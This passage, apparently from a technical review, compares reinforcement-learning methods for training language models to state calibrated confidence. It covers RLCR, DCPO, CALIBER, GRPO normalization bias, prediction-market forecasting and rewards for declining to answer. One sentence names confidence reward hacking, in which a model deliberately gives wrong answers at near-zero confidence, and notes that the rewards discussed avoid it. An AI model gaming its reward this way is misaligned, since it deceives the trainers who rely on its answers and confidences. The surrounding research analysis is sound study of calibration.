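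Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with each method on the same mathematics data, with its long "thinking" mode off. They tested on AIME24, AIME25, MATH-500, and the 2023 and 2024 papers of the AMC, an easier American competition. The table lists GRPO twice because asking the GRPO model for a confidence changed its answers. Where the model stated no confidence, the ECE was calculated from token probabilities.

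| Method | AIME24 accuracy | AIME24 ECE | Mean accuracy, five sets | Mean ECE, five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no stated confidence | 42.5% | 0.370 | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO, stated confidence | 40.0% | 0.515 | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 32.8% | 0.224 | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 41.6% | 0.188 | 60.8% | 0.128 |

The most striking evidence against RLCR is its AIME24 score, which was 7.2 points below GRPO's when both stated a confidence. But AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the gap is about two problems. The researchers sampled each problem four times, which reduces the randomness in the answers but doesn't make up for the small number of problems.

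Over all five sets, the difference between RLCR and GRPO with stated confidence shrinks to 0.9 points. RLCR was more accurate on MATH-500 (90.2 against 88.0 percent) and on both AMC exams, and less accurate on both AIME exams, which are the hardest. RLCR was 3.9 points less accurate than GRPO with no stated confidence, which is the relevant comparison if the developer would otherwise deploy a model that only answers. If users need a stated confidence in either case, the relevant difference is 0.9 points.

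DCPO's advantage over RLCR is easier to interpret, because both models were trained to state a confidence. DCPO was 4.3 points more accurate over the five sets, with almost the same ECE. It also had a higher AUROC on the three sets where a direct comparison is clearest: 0.86 against 0.78 on MATH-500, 0.91 against 0.82 on AIME24, and 0.95 against 0.62 on AIME25. Its responses averaged 1,292 tokens, about the same as GRPO's 1,300, so stating a confidence did not make them noticeably longer.

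The researchers' overconfidence score, "positive calibration error", is often higher than ECE in these results too, although by definition it cannot be. ECE is therefore the safer measure to rely on.

Their ablations removed one part of DCPO at a time and averaged the results over the five sets.

| Version of DCPO | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, *λ* = 0.5 | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Target from individual correctness only, *λ* = 0 | 58.7% | 0.138 |
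| Target from group accuracy only, *λ* = 1 | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| No separation of the two rewards | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| Confidence not trained on the current model's own responses | 56.3% | 0.223 |

Merging the rewards lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled ECE, which supports separating them. But RLCR also merges its rewards, and its ECE is only 0.139, compared with 0.258 for the merged version here. Some of the damage must therefore come from the particular rewards that were merged, possibly the absolute error.

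Changing *λ* affects only the reward on the confidence tokens, so it should not change accuracy if training fully separates confidence from answers. In a wider sweep of *λ*, however, accuracy ranged from 58.7 percent at *λ* = 0 to 61.1 percent at *λ* = 0.75. Either the confidence reward still affects the answers through the shared weights, or accuracy varies randomly by a couple of points between training runs. Ma and colleagues report no repeated training runs that would show which explanation is right. If the variation is random, chance alone can shift accuracy by about half of DCPO's lead over RLCR.

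They also dismiss separate classifiers, on weaker grounds. Their classifier was a small network that received only the 20 highest token probabilities at each step, and it reached an average AUROC of 0.575. The classifiers in the RLCR experiments took the whole solution as input and reached 0.78 on mathematics.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

Mixing the group's accuracy with the individual result makes one number represent both how likely the model is to solve the problem and whether this particular solution is right. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to give two numbers instead. The model writes the first before reasoning, and its target is the share of correct responses in the group. It writes the second after the answer, and the target is whether that answer is correct. The reward adds squared-error scores for both numbers to the usual points for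 correctness and format, and the total applies to every token, without masks.

One of their examples is about a flu outbreak. It starts with one infected person, and in each round every infected person infects the same number of others. After two rounds, 196 people have had the disease, and the model has to find how many people each person infects per round. The model began with a confidence of 0.8. It then set up the wrong equation, found that no whole number solved it, guessed 14 (the answer is 13), and ended with a confidence of 0.3.

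When both confidence numbers were trained from the start, the first collapsed to a handful of values. All the responses in a group have the same target for that number, so if the model writes similar numbers each time, the rewards hardly differ and give GRPO little training signal. The researchers therefore trained only the first number to begin with, for 400 of the 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 of the 500 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

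They compared the result with other combinations of position and target, using the same Big-Math problems, the same algorithm and 32 responses per problem throughout. The table's scores for CALIBER are based on the second confidence.

| When the model states confidence, and its target | 7B accuracy | ECE | AUROC | 30B accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, no confidence target | 78.9% | 0.211 | 0.502 | 83.3% | 0.162 | 0.528 |
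| After, individual result (RLCR) | 78.6% | 0.092 | 0.753 | 82.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| After, group accuracy | 79.3% | 0.079 | 0.793 | 82.7% | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| Before, group accuracy | 80.1% | 0.070 | 0.681 | 82.8% | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| After, equal mixture of the two | 78.9% | 0.059 | 0.780 | 81.7% | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| Both (CALIBER) | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 |

At 7 billion parameters, CALIBER had the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC, but its accuracy was 0.9 points lower than RLVR's. At 30 billion, its ECE was only 0.007 lower than RLCR's, and RLCR had better AUROC and accuracy. The researchers chose one checkpoint per method by its ECE and AUROC on the same 1,000 problems they used for the reported results, so all of these figures make the methods look somewhat better than they are, and differences of a few thousandths mean little.

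The 30-billion-parameter model that stated its confidence only before reasoning had an ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.508, so it had learned little beyond its average accuracy. At that size, CALIBER's first number was not much better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.936 before correct answers and 0.912 before wrong ones, although the model solved only 82 percent of the problems. The second number separated them more clearly, averaging 0.868 after correct answers and 0.646 after wrong ones.

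To test whether each number needs its own target, Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets. This raised the larger model's ECE from 0.022 to 0.087. The smaller model had a slightly lower ECE with the targets swapped (0.024 against 0.028) and was 1.3 points more accurate. On the trained task, the results therefore support matching targets to positions only for the larger model.

The row with the mixed target bears on the dispute over gradients because it uses DCPO's target with squared error and no masks. This version lost no accuracy at 7 billion parameters and 1.6 points at 30 billion, less than the several points we would expect if masks were essential for protecting accuracy.

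### Adding a confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, also ask for two numbers, but the extra one is the model's confidence that its reasoning is sound. Nobody grades the reasoning. With $c_a$ as the confidence in the answer and $c_r$ as the confidence in the reasoning, they subtract a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} \lambda_{\text{pos}}\,(c_a - c_r)^2 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,c_r^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

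After a correct answer the two numbers should agree, and after a wrong one the confidence in the reasoning should be low.

This penalty makes the combined reward improper. If both weights equal *λ* and the answer has a chance *p* of being correct, the best confidence to state is

$$c_a = \frac{p}{1 + \lambda\,p(1 - p)}$$

which is always below *p* for an uncertain answer. At a 70 percent chance, it is 0.69 with a weight of 0.1 and 0.58 with a weight of 1. The reward therefore favours some underconfidence. That may help in practice, since models trained with RLCR often remain overconfident, and a target slightly below the truth could bring them closer to it.

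Lee and Lee trained three models on Big-Math and averaged the results over six mathematics sets.

| Model | RLVR accuracy | RLCR accuracy | RL-ARC accuracy | RLVR ECE | RLCR ECE | RL-ARC ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

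RL-ARC was better than RLCR in every row, though on Qwen3-8B the differences in accuracy and ECE were negligible. Its clearest gain on that model was in AUROC, at 0.83 compared with 0.76 for RLCR. A separately trained confidence estimator also reached 0.83 on Qwen3-8B, and on Qwen2.5-7B it beat RL-ARC by 0.72 to 0.60.

### How much accuracy RLCR costs

RLCR is the best-tested joint method, because all four groups compared it with a correctness-only reward. The table shows their results on tasks similar to the training data. Where Ma and colleagues report separate results for each benchmark, the table gives the unweighted average.

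| Source | Model and task | Correctness only | RLCR | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | −0.9 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | −0.2 |
| | OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% | −0.4 |
| | Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% | −0.9 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics, both stating confidence | 57.4% | 56.5% | −0.9 |
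| | Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 64.3% | 59.8% | −4.5 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 14.1% | 10.6% | −3.5 |
| | Qwen3-8B, programming | 51.4% | 48.2% | −3.2 |
| Finlay and colleagues | 7B model, mathematics | 78.9% | 78.6% | −0.3 |
| | 30B model, mathematics | 83.3% | 82.6% | −0.7 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% | −2.0 |
| | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% | −0.6 |
| | Llama 8B (distilled), mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% | −7.4 |
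| | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 56.3% | 54.7% | −1.6 |

Most of these differences are too small to be meaningful individually, but RLCR is less accurate in all fourteen comparisons. If it did not reduce accuracy, it should have been more accurate in some of them. RLCR most likely causes a small loss of accuracy, typically about one point, with much larger losses in some settings.

The larger losses are harder to explain. Ma and colleagues do not say whether the GRPO models in their other three comparisons had to state a confidence. With Qwen3-8B on mathematics, that requirement alone lowered GRPO's accuracy by three points, so it could account for much of those losses, but not all. On MATH-500, which has enough problems for a meaningful test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.3 percent with GRPO and 28.8 percent with RLCR. Lee and Lee also saw their largest loss with a Llama model. Both groups were comparing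 RLCR with their own method and had little reason to tune it, though the same is true of Finlay and colleagues, who found almost no loss.

The training settings also differed. Damani and colleagues and Finlay and colleagues sampled 32 responses per problem and omitted GRPO's division by the standard deviation. None of their six comparisons shows an accuracy loss of more than 0.9 points. Ma and colleagues sampled eight responses per problem. Their description of GRPO includes the division, and they don't mention omitting it for RLCR. None of the three groups varied either setting on its own in RLCR training.

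## How the learning algorithm can distort the confidence

A strictly proper reward makes honest confidence the best choice on average, but the learning algorithm can change the reward before the model learns from it. GRPO does this by dividing each reward by the standard deviation of its group. Damani and colleagues left this step out of RLCR. The harm is easiest to see in forecasting, where the model samples several probabilities for one future event and a single outcome determines all their scores.

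### How a forecast of 70 percent drifts to certainty

Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening and the model's forecasts are already close to 0.7. Under the Brier reward −(*c* − *y*)², a small rise in the forecast *c* changes the reward at a rate of 2(*y* − *c*). At *c* = 0.7, the rate is +0.6 if the event happens, and training pushes the forecast up. If the event doesn't happen, the rate is −1.4 and training pushes the forecast down. The upward push is weaker but more frequent, so the two cancel on average (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42) and the forecast stays near 0.7.

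Dividing by the standard deviation upsets this balance. If the forecasts in a group are near 0.7 with a small spread *s*, their rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.6*s* when the event happens and 1.4*s* when it doesn't. After the division, the upward and downward pushes are equally strong, but the upward push still comes 70 percent of the time, so the net push is upward. It is also upward at 0.8 and 0.95, so the forecast drifts toward 1. For an event with a 30 percent chance, the forecast drifts toward 0.

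The table shows this calculation for a group of three forecasts. The last two columns give the average advantage over the two outcomes, weighted 70 to 30.

| Forecast | Reward if the event happens | Reward if it doesn't | Average advantage, mean subtracted | Average advantage, also divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.36 | −0.003 | −0.54 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | +0.007 | +0.11 |
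| 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.003 | +0.43 |

When a model's forecasts for a question are close together, the rewards left after group normalization's division push them towards one end of the scale, in the same direction as absolute error would. Switching to another proper score doesn't help, because all the usual ones score a higher forecast better if the event happens and worse if it doesn't, and the division preserves little more than that ordering. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five proper rewards that emphasise different parts of the probability range, but group normalization would erase most of those differences when the forecasts are similar.

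Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derived the general form of the bias. Let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the rewards a forecast gets if the event happens and if it doesn't, with group means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$. For large groups, the expected GRPO advantage is approximately

$$\frac{p\,(r_1 - \mu_1)}{\sigma_1} + \frac{(1 - p)\,(r_0 - \mu_0)}{\sigma_0}$$

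Without the two divisors, this is the true advantage. If the model's forecasts are spread evenly over the whole scale, the divisors are equal and introduce no bias. As the forecasts concentrate above 0.5, $\sigma_0$ grows larger than $\sigma_1$, and the penalty for overconfidence counts for less. The ratio $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$ is about 2.3 for forecasts clustered at 0.7 and 9 for forecasts clustered at 0.9, so the bias gets worse as the model becomes more confident.

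### Four algorithms trained on the same outcomes

Bereket and Leskovec compared standard GRPO with three alternatives, all using a logarithmic reward. The first was a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. The second was REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group. The third was PPO, which subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward.

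Their first experiment used simulated data with known probabilities. They assigned 10,000 yes-or-no questions to 20 categories, gave each category its own random rate of "yes", and drew one answer per question at that rate. In place of a language model, they used a table of adjustable weights that picked a probability from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on results from a gene-silencing screen. The model had to state the chance, from 1% to 99%, that reducing a given gene's activity would strongly affect a set of marker genes in the cell. The test covered genes held out of training.

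| Algorithm | Simulated data, ECE | AUROC | Gene screen, ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO, no division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

On the simulated data, the model trained with GRPO ended up predicting 0.99 for every category with a rate above one half and 0.01 for every other. The answer it favoured matched the observed one 75.1 percent of the time, and its ECE is the difference between that figure and 99 percent. AUROC also fell, because a model that uses only two values can't rank a 60 percent event below a 95 percent one. Accuracy was the same for all four algorithms, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the miscalibration.

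The gene-screen comparison is slightly unfair to GRPO. The researchers picked the best checkpoint of the other three models by validation reward, then took GRPO's from the same training step, although its validation reward had begun to fall early on. The ECE of 0.292 is therefore the result of continued GRPO training, and stopping earlier would have produced a less extreme model. The calibration of the other three models also depends on the mix of test cases, which had equal numbers of strong and weak effects. Strong effects are rare in the original screen, so the same models would probably give far too high probabilities on an ordinary sample of genes.

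Removing the division fixes this. Subtracting only the group mean gives, on average, the true advantage multiplied by (*G* − 1)/*G*, where *G* is the number of responses in the group. This factor only makes the training steps slightly smaller. Bereket and Leskovec also checked clipping, the limit that PPO and GRPO place on each update, and found that it caused no bias.

They didn't train a model with the Brier reward, but they calculated its advantages and saw the same pattern. They expect the same for strictly proper scores in general.

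### When some of the sampled answers are right and others wrong

In RLCR training, unlike in forecasting, responses to the same question can differ in correctness. If ten responses all state a confidence near 0.7 and seven are right, each right one pushes confidence up with a strength of 0.6 and each wrong one pushes it down with a strength of 1.4. These pushes sum to zero, and dividing them all by the same number doesn't change that.

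This protection fails in groups where every response is right or every response is wrong. If a model has a 70 percent chance of success on each attempt, all eight answers in a group will be right about 6 percent of the time, and all wrong less than once in 10,000 groups. When all eight are right, their rewards differ only because of the stated confidence. The standard deviation is then small, and dividing by it turns small differences in reward into full-sized advantages that favour higher confidence. In a mixed group, most of the standard deviation comes from the gap between right and wrong answers, so the signal about confidence stays weak. A few all-right or all-wrong groups can therefore outweigh the many mixed ones. With 32 responses per question, all of them would be right only about once in 90,000 groups.

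Larger groups don't help if the model gives the same answer every time. Suppose it does so on a class of questions and is right on 70 percent of them. Each question then works like a forecast with a single outcome, and the full bias applies. Training for correctness tends to narrow the range of answers, so this should become more common as training goes on. It is also the normal case when a trainer fixes the answer and samples only the confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues did this, but their algorithm, PPO, has no such division.

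The RLCR experiments did not isolate this effect, so its size there is unknown, but a developer has little reason to take the risk. Dividing all rewards in a training batch by the same number would keep them on a convenient scale and largely avoid the bias, because the divisor would be the same however each event turned out.

### Training on questions from a prediction market

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem when training a model to forecast real events. They trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Each prompt included news headlines from before a randomly chosen prediction date. The reward was the negative Brier score, or −1 if the response contained no valid probability. The model saw the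 questions in chronological order and each only once, because on a second pass it would already have learned the outcomes.

One study compared standard GRPO, GRPO without division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, DPO, and a version of ReMax that subtracts a learned baseline from the reward. With standard GRPO, 39.3 percent of forecasts were below 10 percent or above 90 percent, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9 percent. These shares don't measure calibration directly, because an extreme forecast can be justified, but a forecast of exactly zero is a clear error when the event is merely unlikely. For example, on the question of whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the output of the model trained with standard GRPO described the chance as "almost zero" and then gave a forecast of 0.000.

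Removing the division made training less stable, and the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a response or wrote broken sentences. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for stray foreign text, gibberish and missing explanations, and capped length. They then trained on a larger dataset, with 100,000 additional questions that a language model wrote from news articles. With the penalties, 13.1 percent of forecasts were extreme and gibberish was less common.

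The test used 1,265 later Polymarket questions. OpenAI's o1, the larger model in the comparison, dates from December 2024 and had no training on this task.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original 14B model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| ReMax, 10,000 questions | 0.199 | 0.067 |
| ReMax, 110,000 questions, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| GRPO without the division, 110,000 questions | 0.192 | 0.054 |
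| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Both models trained on the larger set were clearly better than the original. Their calibration came fairly close to the market's, but their Brier scores did not. Most of the remaining gap is therefore probably in discrimination, meaning that market prices better separated the events that happened from those that didn't. The combined ReMax forecasts beat o1 by a statistically significant margin, but the modified GRPO model's lead over o1 was not significant.

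In a simulation, the ReMax forecasts earned $52 on $433 of bets against the market price, compared with $39 for o1's forecasts. Nearly all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40 and 60 percent. When the market price was closer to 0 or 100 percent, betting against it did no better than chance.

These results do not show how much reinforcement learning was needed. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) calls for comparing training on a proper score with an external calibrator, using the same data, model and amount of computation. Here the calibrator would be a simple correction to the original model's forecasts, fitted to the same resolved questions. It could lower ECE with little computation, but it would not improve the model's ability to interpret the news.

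Later projects have increased the supply of questions. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, applied proper-score rewards to Qwen3-32B, a model more than twice the size. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's forecasts, and computes the rewards once the events resolve. More questions reduce noise in the average outcome, but they can't correct the bias from normalization, because that bias has the same direction on every question.

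### Replacing the outcome with a past win rate

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, changed the reward itself. The task was to estimate a team's chance of winning at a given moment in an American football (NFL) game, with the betting market as the reference. Rewarding each forecast against the game's result failed, they say, because a single result is a noisy target and because the update to the final probability also changed the reasoning before it, which became incoherent.

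To remove the noise, they scored forecasts against how often teams in similar situations had won. If teams with a three-point lead and five minutes left had won 70 percent of earlier games, the target would be 0.7 whatever happened in this one. DCPO's target, the average correctness of a group's answers, wouldn't remove the noise, because all the forecasts in a group share one outcome and the average is always 0 or 1. A fixed target should also remove the bias from normalization. The forecast closest to 0.7 gets the highest reward whoever wins, and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change which forecast that is.

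To protect the reasoning, Singh and colleagues either had the model state a probability directly or masked the reasoning tokens so that the update skipped them. When it stated probabilities directly, a 7-billion-parameter model matched the betting market's calibration and was better calibrated than a frontier model that had not been trained on the task. But its Brier score was no better than the frontier model's, and a simple table-based estimator reached the same score. The market scored slightly better, which the researchers attribute to live information from the game that the other forecasters lacked.

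The tie with the table-based estimator points to the limit of this reward. A model trained to reproduce past win rates gets no extra reward for using details that the win rates don't reflect. The method also needs many similar past cases, which exist for football games but not for most questions on Polymarket.

Single outcomes failed in this experiment, which seems to conflict with the good calibration that both Bereket and Leskovec and Turtel and colleagues got from them. This may be because all the plays in a game share one result. An NFL season has fewer than 300 games, so even tens of thousands of plays from one season contain fewer than 300 independent outcomes. The damage to the reasoning is more consistent across the studies, since the Polymarket models also produced garbled text until the researchers penalised it.

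### Several answers with a probability each

A forecast with two outcomes needs only one number, but a doctor may want several possible diagnoses with a probability for each. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended RLCR to this case. The model reasons once and then writes *K* different answers, each with a confidence $q_i$. With $y_i$ equal to 1 if answer *i* is correct and 0 otherwise, the reward is

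$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} y_i - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} (q_i - y_i)^2$$

The first term counts the correct answers and the second is the average Brier penalty. For a given set of answers, the best $q_i$ is the true chance that answer *i* is correct, and the best set consists of the *K* most likely answers. A set with duplicates earns nothing. If a question has only one correct answer, the model also loses its format reward when the confidences add up to more than 1.

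In one test case, a patient was coughing up blood and had chest pain and a fever. The trained model listed pulmonary embolism at 0.45, pneumonia at 0.35 and tuberculosis at 0.20. The reference list contained pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism. The response scored 1.58, which is 2 for the correct answers minus an average penalty of 0.42.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers per response on medical diagnosis (DDXPlus), short programming tasks (MBPP), and HotpotQA questions with one or both of the useful paragraphs removed. They sampled 32 responses per question and dropped the division by the standard deviation, citing the Polymarket work. The table gives results for the first answer in each set. The set ECE compares the stated chance that at least one of the three answers is right with how often at least one was right.

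| Task | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Set ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | RLCR, one answer | 55% | 0.02 | 0.24 | – |
| | Three answers, correctness only | 42% | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| | Three answers with confidences | 43% | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR, one answer | 17% | 0.13 | 0.16 | – |
| | Three answers, correctness only | 19% | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| | Three answers with confidences | 19% | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
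| Programming | RLCR, one answer | 27% | 0.53 | 0.53 | – |
| | Three answers, correctness only | 49% | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| | Three answers with confidences | 48% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Diagnosis was the clearest success for calibration. The multi-answer model also found more of the correct diagnoses than three separate RLCR responses did, and it used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. But the accuracy of its first diagnosis was 12 percentage points lower than the single-answer model's. A constant confidence of 43 percent would have given a Brier score of about 0.245, so the model had learned its average accuracy on first diagnoses but little about which ones were right.

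On HotpotQA, the multi-answer model was much worse calibrated than single-answer RLCR. Puri and colleagues found that it tended to make the confidences for its three answers add up to 1, as if one of the answers had to be correct. The three answers included the correct one only 27 percent of the time, so the confidences should have added up to about 0.27 on average. The confidences in the medical example also add up to exactly 1, although several diagnoses can be correct at once.

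The reward favours lower total confidence, but training can reinforce lower totals only if the model samples some, and Puri and colleagues say that this didn't happen in practice. The weights in the reward probably made lower totals harder to learn. Each correct answer adds a full point, while the penalty on each confidence is divided by *K*. If all three answers are wrong, lowering the confidences from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.1 each raises the reward by only about 0.10. Summing the penalties instead of averaging them would triple that gain and keep the score proper.

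## Rewarding a model for declining to answer

When a model can either answer or say "I don't know," its choice shows the user only whether its confidence is high enough to answer. The trainer has to set that threshold. Under the correctness-only reward, any chance of being right is enough, so useful refusals require a penalty for wrong answers.

### A penalty that sets the threshold

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, set this cost with a threshold *t* between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If an answer has a chance *p* of being correct, its expected score is

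$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1 - t} = \frac{p - t}{1 - t}$$

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. The table works this out for three thresholds.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at *p* = 0.6 | at *p* = 0.8 | at *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

With a threshold of 0.9, a model that is right four times out of five loses a point per question on average by answering.

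A trainer can get the same threshold by rewarding the model for declining instead. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and declining *t*, answering has the higher expected reward only when the model's probability of being correct is above *t*. More generally, if declining earns *r* and a wrong answer earns −*λ*, the threshold is (*r* + *λ*)/(1 + *λ*). Jha and colleagues (2026) kept *λ* at 1 and varied *r* from −0.95 to 0.3, which moves the threshold from 2.5 to 65 percent.

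Penalizing errors is an old idea. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in the question, for benchmarks rather than for training. They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 short factual questions. All four models declined more often when the penalty was higher. But at penalties of 3 and 9 their average scores were all negative, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

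Earlier models responded even less to stated penalties. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told eleven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that wrong answers would carry penalties of up to 100. The models almost never declined grade-school mathematics problems, and they never declined any of 1,273 medical exam questions. On harder graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's refusals rose from 5 to 21 percent. Stating the penalty can therefore change a model's behaviour, but by less than the penalty warrants, which is a reason to include the penalty in the training reward.

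### From thresholds to scoring rules

The threshold penalty also leads back to stated confidence. Suppose a model writes a confidence *c*, and a simple rule submits its answer whenever *c* is above the threshold and declines otherwise. A trainer can score the same response at every threshold from 0 to 1 and add up the results, giving each threshold a weight *w*(*t*). Only thresholds below *c* contribute, because at the others the rule declines and earns zero. The total reward is therefore

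$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt \quad \text{if the answer is right}, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1 - t}\,dt \quad \text{if it is wrong.}$$

If the true chance of being correct is *p*, stating *c* = *p* leads to the best decision at every threshold. Stating any other *c* leads to a worse decision at the thresholds between *c* and *p*. As long as every threshold has some weight, these worse decisions lower the expected reward, so the score is strictly proper.

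Two choices of weight give simple formulas:

| Weight *w*(*t*) | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Wrong at 0.9 | Wrong at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(1 − *t*) | 2*c* − *c*² | −*c*² | −0.81 | −0.98 |
| 1 | *c* | *c* + ln(1 − *c*) | −1.40 | −3.62 |

The top row is the RLCR reward. Equal weights penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. If the true chance of being correct is 70 percent, stating 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected reward by 0.130, and stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.047. With RLCR, both lower it by 0.040. In both rows, a wrong answer with zero confidence earns the same as declining, so neither reward encourages confidence reward hacking, in which a model deliberately gives wrong answers at near-zero confidence.

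The effect of weighting all thresholds equally depends on how the trainer scores the test. Giving *t* points for a refusal instead of subtracting points for an error multiplies all the differences in score by 1 − *t*, so high thresholds matter less. With this scoring, equal weights give half the RLCR reward plus a constant.

Tan and colleagues prove the general result in their Theorem 2, for any continuous, non-negative weight whose integral up to *c* is finite. They build on the threshold test of Kalai and colleagues and on the averaging in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They trace the study of proper scores for two outcomes to Shuford and colleagues (1966) and Schervish (1989).

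### One model for every threshold

Wu and colleagues first drew a threshold at random between 0 and 1 for each training problem, stated it in the prompt together with the penalty, and used the matching reward. They hoped to train one model that users could make more or less cautious. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on AIME24 at six points during the first 60 training steps.

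The model did not learn to use the threshold in the prompt. Its refusal and error rates hardly changed as the threshold varied. Even at a threshold of 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty, it declined too often, and its accuracy was often below that of a model trained only for correctness. At a threshold of 1, it still gave some wrong answers.

Wu and colleagues blame the noise from changing thresholds. Two features of the design may have made the problem worse. The penalty for a wrong answer, *t*/(1 − *t*), has an infinite average over all thresholds, so a model that ignores the threshold would do best by declining everything. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also remove the effect of the penalty's size. If a model gives the same answer to a question whenever it answers, each group contains refusals and either only right or only wrong answers. After the division, a right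 answer gains as much over declining as a wrong answer loses, whether the penalty is 1 or 9, so the effective threshold is always 50 percent. Wu and colleagues do not say whether they kept the division.

Neither feature explains a similar failure in an experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues. They drew the penalty from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, which average 3.6, and used a version of GRPO without the division. The model's refusal rate rose by only 8 percentage points when the penalty in the prompt went from lowest to highest, compared with 34 points across models trained separately for each penalty. A model trained at a fixed penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the adjustable one. Training with a changing penalty seems to have had largely the same effect as training with its average.

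Wu and colleagues then took the threshold out of the prompt. They had the model write its confidence, trained it on the reward averaged over thresholds, and applied the threshold afterwards. Their main version has the same reward as RLCR, though they derived it differently. Another version puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, which gives a logarithmic reward. They also tried training a model only for correctness and taking its confidence from PPO's critic, the network that PPO trains to predict the reward.

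The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. A decision is right if the model answers correctly, or declines when its answer would have been wrong. The table uses a smoothed version of ECE that needs no bins.

| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy if it always answers | Right decisions at threshold 0.5 | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 36.1% | 38.8% | 0.560 | 0.786 |
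| RLCR reward, stated confidence | 39.5% | 78.2% | 0.177 | 0.902 |
| Logarithmic reward, stated confidence | 36.4% | 77.1% | 0.174 | 0.854 |
| Correctness only, critic | 38.7% | 79.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 |

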